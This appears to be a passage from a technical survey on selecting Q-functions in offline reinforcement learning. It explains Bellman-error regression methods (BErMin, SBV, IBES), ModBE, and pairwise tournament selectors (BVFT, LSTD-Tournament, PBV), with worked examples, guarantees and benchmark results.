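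$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(q) = \max_{h}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(q(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2 - \big(h(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2\Big].$$

Both squares contain the same target, so both contain the same variance, which cancels. For any fixed $h$, the expected difference is

$$\mathcal{E}(q) - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(h(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}q)(s,a))^2\big].$$

This difference never exceeds the true Bellman error and equals it when $h$ is the backup, so we maximize it over $h$. Since $h$ appears only in the subtracted square, maximizing means fitting $h$ to the targets by least squares.

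In the three-state example, the best $h$ has values 0.5, 1 and 0 for both candidates. For the true values, $h$ and the candidate have the same squared error, so the difference is 0. For the wrong values, the candidate's squared error is 0.0625 and that of $h$ is 0.03125, so the difference is 0.03125, which is the correct Bellman error.

Antos and colleagues developed the estimate for training, with the evaluation operator $\mathcal{T}^\pi$. Their algorithm minimizes the difference over $q$ and maximizes it over $h$, a minimax problem like the one in the DICE methods. Selection is easier because the candidates are already trained, so it only requires fitting one $h$ for each.

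The estimate depends on the class of functions from which $h$ is chosen. Suppose the class contains only functions that give A and B the same value, and the candidate predicts 0.5 for all three states. The best $h$ in the class is then the candidate itself, so the estimate is 0, while the true Bellman error is 0.125. A class that is too rich makes the estimate too high. If $h$ can match every target in the log, its squared error is zero and the estimate is the squared TD error again.

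Lee, Tucker and colleagues object in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that choosing this class creates another unsolved model selection problem. *Batch Value-Function Approximation with Only Realizability* makes the stronger claim that Bellman error cannot be estimated from data, and compares candidates in pairs instead.

Without assumptions about the backup, logged data cannot determine a candidate's Bellman error when no state repeats. Imagine a log of 10,000 patients, no two with the same record. Half of them recover, and recovery is worth 1 and non-recovery 0. A candidate predicts 0.5 for everyone. If every patient had a 50% chance of recovery, the candidate's Bellman error is zero, but if the record fully determines who recovers, its squared Bellman error is 0.25 for every patient. Both explanations fit the same log. Regression can distinguish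 them only under the assumption that the backup is simple enough to learn from the available data. Under that assumption, if no reasonable model can predict who recovers, the remaining variation is probably noise.

### BErMin and the size of the regression error

Farahmand and Szepesvári applied regression to selection in 2011 with an algorithm called BErMin. It fits a function $\hat{\mathcal{T}}q$ to the targets of each candidate and measures how far the candidate is from it. As Zitovsky and colleagues describe the method, it then adds an allowance for the regression's own mistakes:

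$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{(1-a)^2}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(q(s_i,a_i) - (\hat{\mathcal{T}}q)(s_i,a_i)\big)^2 + b(q).$$

The sum is over a validation set. With high probability, $b(q)$ must bound the regression's excess risk, which here is the mean squared distance between $\hat{\mathcal{T}}q$ and the true backup. The constant $a$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

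With $a = 0.1$, a candidate with a measured gap of 0.02 and a bound of 0.05 scores 0.075. A second candidate with a gap of 0.04 and a bound of 0.01 scores 0.059, so it is selected. The first candidate's measured gap may be smaller only because its backup was hard to predict.

BErMin has a finite-sample guarantee. With high probability, and up to a remainder that shrinks as $1/n$, the Bellman error of the selected function is at most

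$$\frac{4(1+a)}{(1-a)^2}\,\min_{k}\big[2\,\mathcal{E}(q_k) + 3\,b(q_k)\big].$$

For $a = 0.1$ and very accurate regressions, this is about 11 times the smallest Bellman error in the set. The factor doesn't matter if the candidates include $Q^*$, whose Bellman error is zero, but it could matter a lot if all the candidates are mediocre.

Finding $b(q)$ is difficult because held-out data gives only the regression's total squared error, which is the excess risk plus the variance of the target, and nobody knows how much of the total is variance. With the true values in the three-state example, a perfect regression has a held-out error of 0.125. In an unknown environment, the same figure could come from a bad regression with no noise. Theoretical bounds exist for some kinds of regression, but Zitovsky and colleagues consider the bounds for neural networks inapplicable to problems like Atari, and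 most of them probably far too loose to be useful there. They also note that nobody had evaluated BErMin empirically.

### Supervised Bellman Validation

Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), which Zitovsky and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the regression and drops the bound:

1. Split the logged episodes at random into a training set (80 per cent) and a validation set (20 per cent).
2. Train the candidates $q_1, \ldots, q_K$ on the training set.
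3. For each candidate, compute the targets $y$ and fit $\hat{\mathcal{T}}q_k$ to them on the training set. Try several regression methods and keep the one with the lowest squared error on the validation set.
4. Score the candidate by the average of $(q_k - \hat{\mathcal{T}}q_k)^2$ over the validation set.
5. Return the candidate with the lowest score.

The regression model in SBV can be anything from a polynomial to a deep network. Zitovsky and colleagues prove that SBV's score equals the mean squared Bellman error given unlimited data and an exact least-squares fit. They prove no guarantee for finite samples, so SBV is weaker than BErMin in that respect.

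SBV uses the same data to train the candidates and to estimate their backups, whereas BErMin uses separate data for each. Reusing the data can bias the regression, because the candidate has already adapted to the noise in those transitions. But splitting the data leaves less for each task. Zitovsky and colleagues compared the two approaches using ten Q-functions for the Atari game Seaquest. Regressions on the full, shared training set consistently had lower validation error than regressions on an independent set half the size. The experiment measured how well the regressions predicted their targets, but did not test whether they led to better selections.

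SBV has no bound on the regression error, but a user can run two checks on the validation set. An SBV score above the mean squared TD error signals a problem, because the true mean squared TD error equals the true mean squared Bellman error plus a variance, which can't be negative. A regression that predicts the targets less well than the candidate itself does is also a bad sign. A regression that passes both checks may still be poor.

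### Identifiable BE Selection

Identifiable BE Selection (IBES), from the 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, returns to the difference of two squares that Antos and colleagues introduced, but predicts the Bellman error directly instead of the backup. Let $\delta = y - q(s,a)$ be the TD error and let $g = h - q$ be the auxiliary function minus the candidate. Then $q - y = -\delta$ and $h - y = g - \delta$, so

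$$(q-y)^2 - (h-y)^2 = \delta^2 - (g-\delta)^2 = 2g\delta - g^2.$$

The mean of $\delta$ for a given state and action is $\mathcal{T}q - q$, so a regression of $\delta$ on states and actions learns the signed gap between the backup and the candidate. For a training set $D$, a validation set $D_{\text{val}}$ and function classes $\mathcal{G}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{G}_M$, such as networks of different sizes, IBES treats each candidate as follows:

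1. Compute $\delta$ for every logged transition.
2. For each class $\mathcal{G}_m$, fit $\hat g_m$ to the values of $\delta$ by least squares on $D$.
3. Compute the average of $(\hat g_m - \delta)^2$ on $D_{\text{val}}$ and keep the function $\hat g$ with the lowest average.
4. Score the candidate by the average of $2\hat g\delta - \hat g^2$ over $D$.

The selector returns the candidate with the lowest score. In the three-state example, the TD errors of the true values average zero in every state, so $\hat g$ and the score are both zero. For the wrong values, $\hat g$ is 0 in $s$, 0.25 in A and −0.25 in B. The score is 0 in $s$ and $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.25 - 0.0625 = 0.0625$ in A, and it is the same in B. Its average over the log is 0.03125, which equals the true Bellman error.

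This formula removes the noise and is less sensitive than SBV's to regression errors. Suppose a candidate is 0.3 below its backup, so its squared Bellman error is 0.09, and the regression is off by 0.1.

| Regression's prediction of the backup | SBV's formula | IBES's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 too low | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 too high | 0.16 | 0.08 |

On average over new data, the IBES formula is too low by exactly the square of the regression's error, here 0.01. SBV's formula also contains twice the product of that error and the Bellman error, a term that is usually larger. However, IBES computes its score on the data it used to fit $\hat g$, so a network that has partly memorised the noise pushes the score up. A network that has memorised the noise completely gives $\hat g = \delta$ and a score of $\delta^2$, the squared TD error. A network too simple to detect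 any pattern gives $\hat g = 0$ and a score of zero for every candidate. The size of the network therefore has to suit the problem.

Liu and colleagues argue that the Bellman error is often easier to predict than the backup. If a candidate $q$ is close to $Q^*$, its backup is also close to $Q^*$, which may be a complicated function of a game screen or a patient's record. Its Bellman error is close to zero everywhere, so even a tiny network can approximate it. Subtracting $q(s,a)$ from the target doesn't change the target's variance for a given state and action, but a smaller network has less capacity to fit the noise.

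This argument applies only to good candidates. The Bellman error of a bad candidate can be as complicated as its backup, and a small network may fit only part of that error. This is harmless as long as the network fits enough of it to rank the bad candidate below the good one.

### Why held-out data can tune the regression

Lee and colleagues objected that someone still has to choose the regression. SBV and IBES choose it as in supervised learning, by holding out data. This works because the targets for a given candidate, computed once from the log, stay the same whichever network is used to predict them. Every network's held-out error therefore contains the same variance, so the network with the lowest error is also the closest to the true backup, apart from sampling error. FQE lacks this advantage because changing the network changes the targets in all later rounds.

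Ranking Q-functions from different runs of fitted Q-iteration by the training loss computed on held-out data can be misleading. Within a training round the targets are fixed, so their variance doesn't affect which function has the lowest loss. But different runs have different targets with different variances, and the run with less noisy targets may have a lower loss even if its true errors are larger.

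Another shortcut is to train the candidate for one more round and measure how much it changes. This is the same as SBV with the candidate's own function class as the regression class. If that class gives A and B the same value, training settles on 0.5 for all three states. One more round changes nothing, so the estimated Bellman error is zero instead of 0.125. We could detect the error with a separate regression that uses a class that can distinguish A from B.

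Held-out data can show which of the regressions tried is best, but not whether it is good enough, because the variance is still unknown. On Atari, the network designs commonly used in reinforcement learning predicted the backups poorly, so Zitovsky and colleagues had to add components from image recognition, such as batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers. Someone who had tried only the usual designs would have had no direct way to tell how much accuracy was missing.

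### ModBE for nested function classes

Lee and colleagues' algorithm ModBE ("model selection via Bellman error") chooses between nested function classes $\mathcal{F}_1 \subseteq \mathcal{F}_2 \subseteq \ldots \subseteq \mathcal{F}_M$ without estimating the Bellman error of each candidate. It starts with the smallest class and trains a Q-function $f$, for instance by fitted Q-iteration. It then fits a function $g$ from a larger class to the same targets, $r + \max_{a'} f(s',a')$, and compares the held-out squared errors of $f$ and $g$. The variance of the targets contributes equally to both errors, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

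If $g$ is better by more than a set tolerance, the smaller class could not represent the backup, so it was not Bellman complete. ModBE then trains again with the next class, and stops when no larger class improves the fit by more than the tolerance. If $\mathcal{F}_1$ contains only functions that give A and B the same value and $\mathcal{F}_2$ is a full table, $f$ predicts 0.5 everywhere, with a squared error of 0.125. The error of $g$ is zero, so with enough data ModBE rejects $\mathcal{F}_1$.

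The tolerance stops the algorithm from switching to a larger class because of chance differences. With the right tolerance and enough coverage of all policies, Lee and colleagues prove that the final policy falls short of an optimal one by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C H^3 \log|\mathcal{F}_{k^*}|}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal{F}_{k^*}$ is the smallest Bellman-complete class, $|\mathcal{F}_{k^*}|$ is the number of functions in it and $n$ is the number of transitions for each step. This is the same rate, up to constants and logarithms, as if someone had revealed the right class in advance. Larger classes in the list do not worsen it.

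ModBE can choose the width of a network, but its weakness is that it can't choose a learning rate or select among Q-functions that different algorithms have already produced. SBV and IBES can compare any set of Q-functions.

Lee and colleagues tested ModBE on two simulated control tasks, with networks of different widths and 20 runs each. They compared it with choosing the class that had the lowest held-out estimate of the Bellman error. On CartPole, where the aim is to balance a pole on a moving cart, both methods matched the best class, and ModBE was slightly better. On MountainCar, where a weak car must build up speed to leave a valley, both struggled to match the best class, but ModBE rejected the poor classes while the held-out estimate did surprisingly badly. The transitions in both tasks are deterministic, so double sampling can't explain the difference. Lee and colleagues suspect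 that imperfect training of the networks made the estimated Bellman errors misleading.

### SBV and the squared TD error as noise rises

Zitovsky and colleagues compared SBV with the squared TD error in their toy environment, this time varying the amount of noise. For each noise level, they used a random policy to generate a small log of 25 episodes with 25 steps each. Selecting by the squared TD error gave rapidly worse policies as the noise increased, while SBV's performance remained stable. The candidates again included $Q^*$, which favoured SBV.

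The two larger simulations from the previous section show the same pattern. One task is to balance a bicycle, with only a small random disturbance to the rider's position. The other is to decide when to treat patients in a mobile health programme, whose condition varies a great deal by chance. The researchers generated ten logs for each task, with 240 episodes per log for the bicycle and 30 for the health programme. SBV did well on both tasks, but the squared TD error did well only on the bicycle.

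They also ran both methods on Atari games, with three logs for each game. The candidates were the shallow and deep networks from the previous section, except in Pong, where all were shallow. The table gives the average return of each method's five highest-ranked policies, on a scale where 0 per cent is the worst possible choice of five and 100 per cent is the best. The range over the three logs is in brackets.

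| Game | SBV | Squared TD error |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% (93–98) | 87% (77–98) |
| Breakout | 81% (73–90) | 64% (43–77) |
| Asterix | 69% (62–74) | 60% (51–67) |
| Seaquest | 65% (60–71) | 47% (44–52) |

SBV has the higher average in all four games, but the ranges overlap in every game except Seaquest. With only three logs per game, the size of the advantage in the other games is uncertain. The researchers also used both methods to decide when to stop training with the better network design. Stopping based on SBV was at least as good as training to the end on every log, while stopping based on the squared TD error was worse on at least one.

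### IBES against other regressions

Liu and colleagues compared Bellman-error selectors on Cartpole and on Acrobot, in which a two-part pendulum must swing its tip above a given height. They also ran a random version of each task with "sticky" actions, where the environment repeats an action with probability 25 per cent, up to four times. They trained 90 candidates with CQL, varying the learning rate, network size, regularisation and length of training. They kept these candidates fixed over ten runs and drew new selection data for each run, so the differences between runs came only from the selection data.

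The comparison included IBES-TQ, a variant that tunes its network in the same way as IBES and differs only in predicting the backup instead of the Bellman error. IBES needed much less data than IBES-TQ or SBV to reach a low top-1 regret in all four environments. Its advantage over IBES-TQ supports the argument that the Bellman error is easier to learn than the backup. With enough data, all the Bellman-error methods converged to the same performance, so IBES is useful mainly when the log is small.

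The same experiment tested whether tuning the network helped. The full version of IBES chose between 32, 64, 128 and 256 hidden units for each candidate, while one restricted version always used 32 and another always used 256. The full version's regret was generally no higher than that of either restricted version. The 256-unit version caught up as the log grew, as one would expect if its problem was fitting noise. With sticky actions, the 32-unit version did badly even on large logs, presumably because its network was too small to represent the Bellman errors well.

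These tasks are small, and Liu and colleagues designed the selection data to cover the candidate policies and a nearly optimal policy well. They did not include SBV in their Atari experiment, so it is unclear whether predicting the Bellman error directly has the same advantage when the states are images.

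## Selecting by comparing candidate value functions in pairs

SBV and IBES fit a separate regression for every candidate, and their users cannot be sure that the regression is good enough. Another group of selectors needs no extra model. These selectors multiply the TD error by a fixed function of state and action instead of squaring it, so that the noise averages out. For a candidate $q$ with sampled target $y$ and any such test function $f$,

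$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(s,a)\,(q(s,a)-y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f(s,a)\,(q(s,a)-(\mathcal{T}q)(s,a))\big],$$

because the targets for a given state and action average to the backup. The right-hand side is zero for the true value function, whatever $f$ is, and one next state per transition is enough to estimate the left-hand side.

The difficulty is finding a test function that gives a wrong candidate a non-zero average. In the three-state example from the previous section, the wrong candidate is 0.25 too low for A and 0.25 too high for B. If $f$ is 1 everywhere, these errors cancel and the average is zero, as it is for the true values.

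Pairwise selectors build their test functions from the candidates. If one candidate is the true value function, comparing the others with it exposes their errors, even though nobody knows which candidate that is.

Of the three methods below, BVFT selects an estimate of $Q^*$, so its choice directly gives a policy to deploy. The other two, LSTD-Tournament and pairwise Bellman validation, select an estimate of $Q^\pi$ for one given policy $\pi$. To choose a policy with them, one must run them once for each policy and compare the resulting value estimates.

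### BVFT: grouping by what two candidates predict

Xie and Jiang introduced Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) in 2021, in *Batch Value-Function Approximation with Only Realizability*. It works as follows:

1. Round the predictions of every candidate to a grid, for instance to the nearest 0.1.
2. For two candidates $q_i$ and $q_j$, put logged state-action pairs in the same group if the rounded $q_i$ is the same for all of them and the rounded $q_j$ is too.
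3. Compute the targets $r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_i(s',a')$ and average them within each group.
4. Compute the root-mean-square gap between $q_i$ and these group averages over the log.
5. Score $q_i$ by its largest gap over all choices of $q_j$, and return the greedy policy of the candidate with the lowest score.

BVFT uses the group averages in place of SBV's regression. States in the same group may have nothing in common except the two predictions, and the number of groups depends on the grid, not on the number of states. BVFT forms the groups from the candidates' outputs, so it does not need to assume that $Q^*$ is constant over certain regions of the state space. Zhang and Jiang point out that BVFT is commonly but mistakenly thought to need this assumption.

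The table shows the mean squared gaps in the three-state example, with a third candidate that predicts 0.5 for every state.

| Candidate (values of $s$, A, B) | Paired with the true values | Paired with the wrong values | Paired with the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong: 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Constant: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

When the constant candidate is paired with itself, all transitions fall into one group with an average target of 0.5, so the candidate appears to have no error. Pairing it with the true values separates A from B and reveals the error.

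Most pairings in a large set don't include $Q^*$, but they do no harm. Rounding aside, $Q^*$ has a single value within each group in any pairing that includes it. It equals its own backup, so the targets in each group average to that value and the gap is zero. A candidate's score is its largest gap across pairings, so the score of $Q^*$ is also zero. Every other candidate is paired with $Q^*$ once, and its other pairings can raise its score but can't lower it below the gap from that pairing.

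If the log covers every state and action, a wrong candidate always has a positive gap when paired with $Q^*$. This is because averaging within groups cannot increase the largest difference between two functions, and the Bellman backup multiplies that difference by at most $\gamma$. The two steps together therefore have only one fixed point, which is $Q^*$ if $Q^*$ is constant within each group. With most other function classes, the fitting step can increase the largest difference, which is why FQE could diverge in the seven-state example even though its class contained the true values.

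With ten grid values, grouping by two candidates produces at most 100 groups. Grouping by all 15 at once would make the pairings unnecessary, but it could produce $10^{15}$ groups, far more than any log could fill.

### Why BVFT needs so much data

Before BVFT, researchers had conjectured that realizability alone was not enough to learn a good policy from a log of reasonable size. Xie and Jiang disproved the conjecture, though under a stricter coverage assumption than most of the literature uses. For $K$ candidates that include $Q^*$, a return within $\varepsilon V_{\max}$ of the optimum takes on the order of

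$$\frac{C^2 \ln(K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4 (1-\gamma)^8}$$

transitions, up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures coverage in this stricter sense.

The $1/\varepsilon^4$ is the product of two factors of $1/\varepsilon^2$. A more accurate result needs a finer grid, so the number of grid values grows as $1/\varepsilon$ and the number of groups for two candidates grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. The other factor is the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$ observations needed to estimate an average to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary estimation.

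The grid in the proof is very fine. For $\gamma=0.9$, $C=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the rounding error must be at most $V_{\max}/32{,}000$, so each candidate has about 16,000 possible values and each pair has up to 256 million groups.

If $Q^*$ is not among the candidates, the guarantee contains another term that more data does not reduce. This term is $(4+8\sqrt{C})/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the largest difference, over all states and actions, between $Q^*$ and the closest candidate. With the same $C$ and $\gamma$, the factor is 2,000, so the guarantee is of little use unless some candidate is almost equal to $Q^*$.

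### Choosing the grid

The grid in the theory depends on the unknown $C$, so a user cannot compute it. Zhang and Jiang found a practical rule by working out what happens when the grid is too fine. If no two logged state-action pairs have the same rounded predictions, every group contains a single transition. Each group's average target is then the sampled target, and BVFT's squared score is the mean squared TD error.

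Suppose that every transition in the three-state example has a slightly different record, so that the predictions differ slightly within each state. On a grid fine enough to separate all the transitions, the true values have a squared score of about 0.125 and the wrong values about 0.063, so BVFT selects the wrong values, as the squared TD error does. A moderate grid restores the three groups and gives scores of about 0 for the true values and 0.031 for the wrong ones, so BVFT selects correctly. A grid coarse enough to put everything in one group gives about 0.125 and 0.031, and BVFT selects the wrong values again.

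As the grid gets coarser, the score first falls because averaging removes noise, then rises because rounding adds error. Zhang and Jiang saw this U-shape for all ten candidates in a typical run on Acrobot, the two-part pendulum. They try a range of grids and keep the one with the lowest score, so the user doesn't have to set any hyperparameter by hand. If the chosen grid is too fine, BVFT at worst becomes the squared TD error, which is still a sensible score when there is little noise.

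The researchers tested BVFT on five Atari games and four control tasks from Gym, a collection of simulated environments. The candidates came from offline algorithms such as CQL and, in some tasks, from DQN trained online, with different networks, learning rates and training lengths. In each of 200 or 300 runs, they drew 10 or 15 candidates and usually 50,000 transitions, and measured top-$k$ regret. BVFT almost always did much better than the squared TD error. The same happened on CartPole and Pendulum, where transitions are deterministic, so removing noise cannot be the whole explanation. In some cases BVFT needed only a twentieth as much data as selection by FQE. In a small environment where they could compute $Q^*$, BVFT did nearly as well as a version that used the ideal groups derived from $Q^*$.

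BVFT did worse on benchmarks with continuous actions, where the separately trained Q-functions may all be far from $Q^*$, leaving no good candidate to select. Zhang and Jiang's variant for this case, BVFT-PE, searches for a policy and Q-function pair in which the policy has a high return and the Q-function is close to that policy's $Q^\pi$. Since the trained Q-functions often fit their policies poorly, Zhang and Jiang first refit them with several OPE algorithms, then use BVFT-PE to choose among the results.

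### LSTD-Tournament: candidates as test functions

In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025), Liu and colleagues kept the tournament but replaced the groups. Their method, LSTD-Tournament, builds on an older algorithm, LSTDQ (least-squares temporal-difference learning for Q-functions). LSTDQ assumes that $Q^\pi$ is a weighted sum of known functions and finds the weights by solving a system of linear equations.

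With two candidates, one of which is $Q^\pi$, the candidates themselves can serve as the known functions. We write $Q^\pi = \theta_1 q_i + \theta_2 q_j$, where the right weights are either $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$. LSTDQ requires the TD error of the weighted sum to average zero after multiplication by each known function, which gives two equations for two weights. We don't need to solve them. To check candidate $q_i$, we insert the weights $(1,0)$ and see how far the equations are from holding:

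$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[q_i(s,a)\,(q_i(s,a)-y_i)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[q_j(s,a)\,(q_i(s,a)-y_i)\big],$$

where $y_i = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,q_i(s',a')$ is the target under the given policy. Both are zero if $q_i = Q^\pi$. With more than two candidates, the score is the largest violation over all of them:

$$\text{score}(q_i) = \max_k \Big|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[q_k(s,a)\,(q_i(s,a)-y_i)\big]\Big|.$$

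In practice one replaces the expectations by averages over the log.

The three-state example has only one action, so $Q^\pi$ and $Q^*$ are the same. The TD error of the true values averages zero in every state, so their score is 0. The TD error of the wrong values averages 0 in $s$, −0.25 in A and 0.25 in B. A quarter of the transitions start in A and a quarter in B. Multiplying these errors by the true values, which are 1 for A and 0 for B, gives an average of $0.25 \times 1 \times (-0.25) = -0.0625$. Multiplying them by the wrong values gives an average of about −0.031. The wrong candidate's score is therefore 0.0625, and the selector picks the true values.

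On a real log, the true values would not score exactly zero, because the TD error from $s$ is randomly 0.5 or −0.5. But with 3,200 transitions, the standard error of the average is only about 0.003, and it shrinks as the log grows, unlike the noise in the squared TD error.

If $Q^\pi$ is one of the $m$ candidates, Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate of $J(\pi)$ from the selected function is off by at most

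$$\max_{i \ne i^*} \frac{24\,V_{\max}^3}{\sigma_{\min}(A_{i,i^*})}\sqrt{\frac{\log(8m/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $i^*$ is the index of $Q^\pi$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the two linear equations, which measures how close the matrix is to having no inverse. The required number of transitions grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, compared with BVFT's $1/\varepsilon^4$, and there is no grid to choose.

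The constant can be enormous, though. For the two candidates in the three-state example, $\sigma_{\min}$ is about 0.01, and the formula requires about 3.4 billion transitions for an error of 0.1, when a few thousand would be enough in practice. The singular value shrinks further as candidates become more similar. If the wrong candidate predicted 0.99 and 0.01 for A and B, $\sigma_{\min}$ would be about 0.00001, even though choosing that candidate would hardly matter.

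In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues modified the score by replacing the test function $q_j$ with the difference $q_j - q_i$ and dividing each test function by its standard deviation in the log. They gave no guarantee for this normalised version. Van der Laan and colleagues have since shown that it can fail when a test function varies mainly in rare states that happen to be missing from the validation log. The estimated standard deviation is then too small, and dividing by it inflates the score. They construct a case in which the normalised version selects a bad candidate although a nearly perfect one is available.

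### Testing selectors on altered simulators

Testing a selector for $Q^\pi$ requires candidates of known quality. Earlier studies often trained them with FQE, but Liu and colleagues found in preliminary work that FQE often diverged for policies trained with CQL, and the experimenter had little control over how good the candidates were. They instead made 15 versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, varying either gravity or the amount of random force. One version serves as the real environment and generates the log. The candidates are the target policy's Q-functions in the 15 versions, so they always include the exact $Q^\pi$, apart from simulation error.

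The selectors use the Q-functions only at the logged states and the next states. For a log of 3,200 transitions, this means 6,400 numbers per candidate. Liu and colleagues estimated each number without training a network, by averaging 128 simulated episodes of up to 1,024 steps. They tested ten target policies, treating three of the versions in turn as the real world. The log came from one of the target policies, with random noise added to 30 per cent of its actions. They measured a selector's error as the difference between the policy's true value and its value in the selected version. They prefer this measure to the correlation between scores and errors, which Fujimoto and colleagues had criticised, because they expect the correlation to be poor even when the selection is good.

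LSTD-Tournament was the most reliable method. Other methods sometimes beat it in one version of Hopper but failed badly in another. For example, choosing the simulator that best predicted the next state failed when the random force was large. BVFT mostly made the same choices as the squared TD error, presumably because 3,200 transitions were too few to fill useful groups. Zhang and Jiang's results with 50,000 transitions were quite different, which suggests that BVFT's large data requirement matters in practice.

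Liu and colleagues also designed selectors that had access to the candidate simulators, and compared them with LSTD-Tournament on sets of five candidates. One of these selectors estimates the Bellman error by regression, as SBV does, but takes the possible backups from the simulators. They expected the extra information to help, but LSTD-Tournament was more robust and generally did better.

Another experiment varied how much the candidates differed from one another. Selection errors were largest for moderate differences. If the candidates are very similar, any choice gives a good estimate, and if they are very different, the right one is easy to recognise. The smaller errors for similar candidates support the view that the poor guarantee for nearly identical ones is a weakness of the bound more than of the method. Removing the true version from the set and moving the remaining candidates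 further away from it raised the errors of all the methods similarly.

Poor coverage was a more serious problem. When the logs came from policies trained under much stronger gravity, no selector did well in every case, and in one version LSTD-Tournament did worse than choosing at random.

### Pairwise Bellman validation

In 2026, van der Laan and colleagues proposed pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), which uses the differences between candidates as test functions. To see why, let $\Delta_i = q_i - Q^\pi$ be the error of candidate $q_i$. The TD error of $q_i$ averages $\Delta_i(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta_i(s',a')]$ for a given state and action, where $a'$ is an action of the policy. If we could use $\Delta_i$ itself as the test function, we would get

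$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\Delta_i(s,a)\,(q_i(s,a)-y_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\Delta_i(s,a)^2 - \gamma\,\Delta_i(s,a)\,\Delta_i(s',a')\big].$$

This is the mean squared value error minus a correction for the next step. If the logged data follow the policy's stationary distribution, this quantity is at least $(1-\gamma)$ times the mean squared value error, so it can be small only if $q_i$ is accurate. We don't know $\Delta_i$, but $q_i - q_j$ equals $\Delta_i$ when $q_j$ is the true value function and is close to $\Delta_i$ when $q_j$ is nearly right.

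With $h_{ij} = q_i - q_j$, and $h'_{ij}$ for the value of this difference at the next state, averaged over the policy's actions, the score is

$$\max_j\Big\{\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[h_{ij}\,(q_i-y_i)\big]\Big| - \tfrac14\Big|\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[h_{ij}\,(h_{ij}-\gamma h'_{ij})\big]\Big|\Big\}.$$

The selector computes each candidate's score from averages over a held-out log and returns the candidate with the lowest score. Van der Laan and colleagues also compare each candidate with a function that is zero everywhere, but the selector cannot return that function.

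In the three-state example, the difference between the wrong and the true values is 0 in $s$, −0.25 in A and 0.25 in B. These differences equal the average TD errors of the wrong values, so the first term is 0.031. The second term subtracts a quarter of that, giving the wrong values a score of 0.023, while the true values score 0.

The second term penalizes large differences, which matters when no candidate is exact. Even the best candidate then has some TD error, and a wildly wrong comparator can magnify it. Suppose two states are equally common, the episode ends after one reward, and the true value is 5 in both states. The third candidate in the table might come from a training run that diverged.

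| Candidate's values in the two states | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1 and 5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 3.0 | 0.37 |
| −95 and 5 | 5,005 | 3,752 |

The first candidate is ten times as accurate as the second. But its small error is in the state where the third candidate is about 100 too low, and the product of these two errors gives the first candidate a score of 5.0. Without the penalty, the selector would therefore choose the second candidate. The first term grows in proportion to the difference between the candidate and its comparator, and the penalty grows with the square of that difference, so the penalty cancels the effect of comparators far from the candidate.

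This allows a guarantee that does not require an exact candidate. Let $q^\dagger$ be the candidate closest to $Q^\pi$, with distances measured as root-mean-square averages over the logged distribution. With unlimited data, the selected function's distance from $Q^\pi$ is at most

$$\|q^\dagger - Q^\pi\| + \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\|q^\dagger - \mathcal{T}^\pi q^\dagger\|.$$

With $n$ independent transitions and $K$ candidates, the bound has a further term of order $\frac1\kappa\sqrt{\log(K/\delta)/n}$, so PBV has the same $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate as LSTD-Tournament.

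The constant $\kappa$ comes from a coercivity condition, which requires the penalty average $|\mathbb{E}_\mu[h(h-\gamma h')]|$ to be at least $\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^2]$ for every difference $h$ between the best candidate and another one. Halving $h$ divides both sides by four, so unlike $\sigma_{\min}$, $\kappa$ does not shrink just because two candidates are similar.

Coercivity can fail when the log was not generated by the target policy. Suppose all rewards are zero, the policy moves from state 1 to state 2 and stays there, and $\gamma = 0.9$. A wrong candidate predicts 1 for state 1 and 2 for state 2. Its TD error is $1 - 0.9\times 2 = -0.8$ in state 1 and $2 - 0.9 \times 2 = 0.2$ in state 2. If a third of the logged transitions start in state 1 and the rest in state 2, multiplying by the candidate's own error gives

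$$\tfrac13 \times 1 \times (-0.8) + \tfrac23 \times 2 \times 0.2 = 0.$$

If the only other candidate is the true value function, both it and the wrong candidate score zero, so PBV cannot distinguish them. LSTD-Tournament fails in the same way.

### Weighting the comparison by the policy's visits

The importance-weighted form of PBV avoids this failure. It weights each logged transition by the occupancy ratio, so the averages reflect the target policy's visits. A policy that starts in state 1 of the last example has 10 per cent of its discounted visits there and 90 per cent in state 2. With these weights the sum is $0.1\times(-0.8) + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.28$, and the wrong candidate no longer scores zero.

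Under the policy's own occupancy, coercivity always holds, with a constant of $1-\sqrt{\gamma}$. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and exact ratios, the value error of the selected function is at most

$$1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt\gamma}{1-\sqrt\gamma}}$$

times that of the best candidate, when errors are averaged over the policy's visits. The factor is about 13 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 41 for $\gamma = 0.99$. It is much better than no guarantee, but it still allows a selection far worse than the best available.

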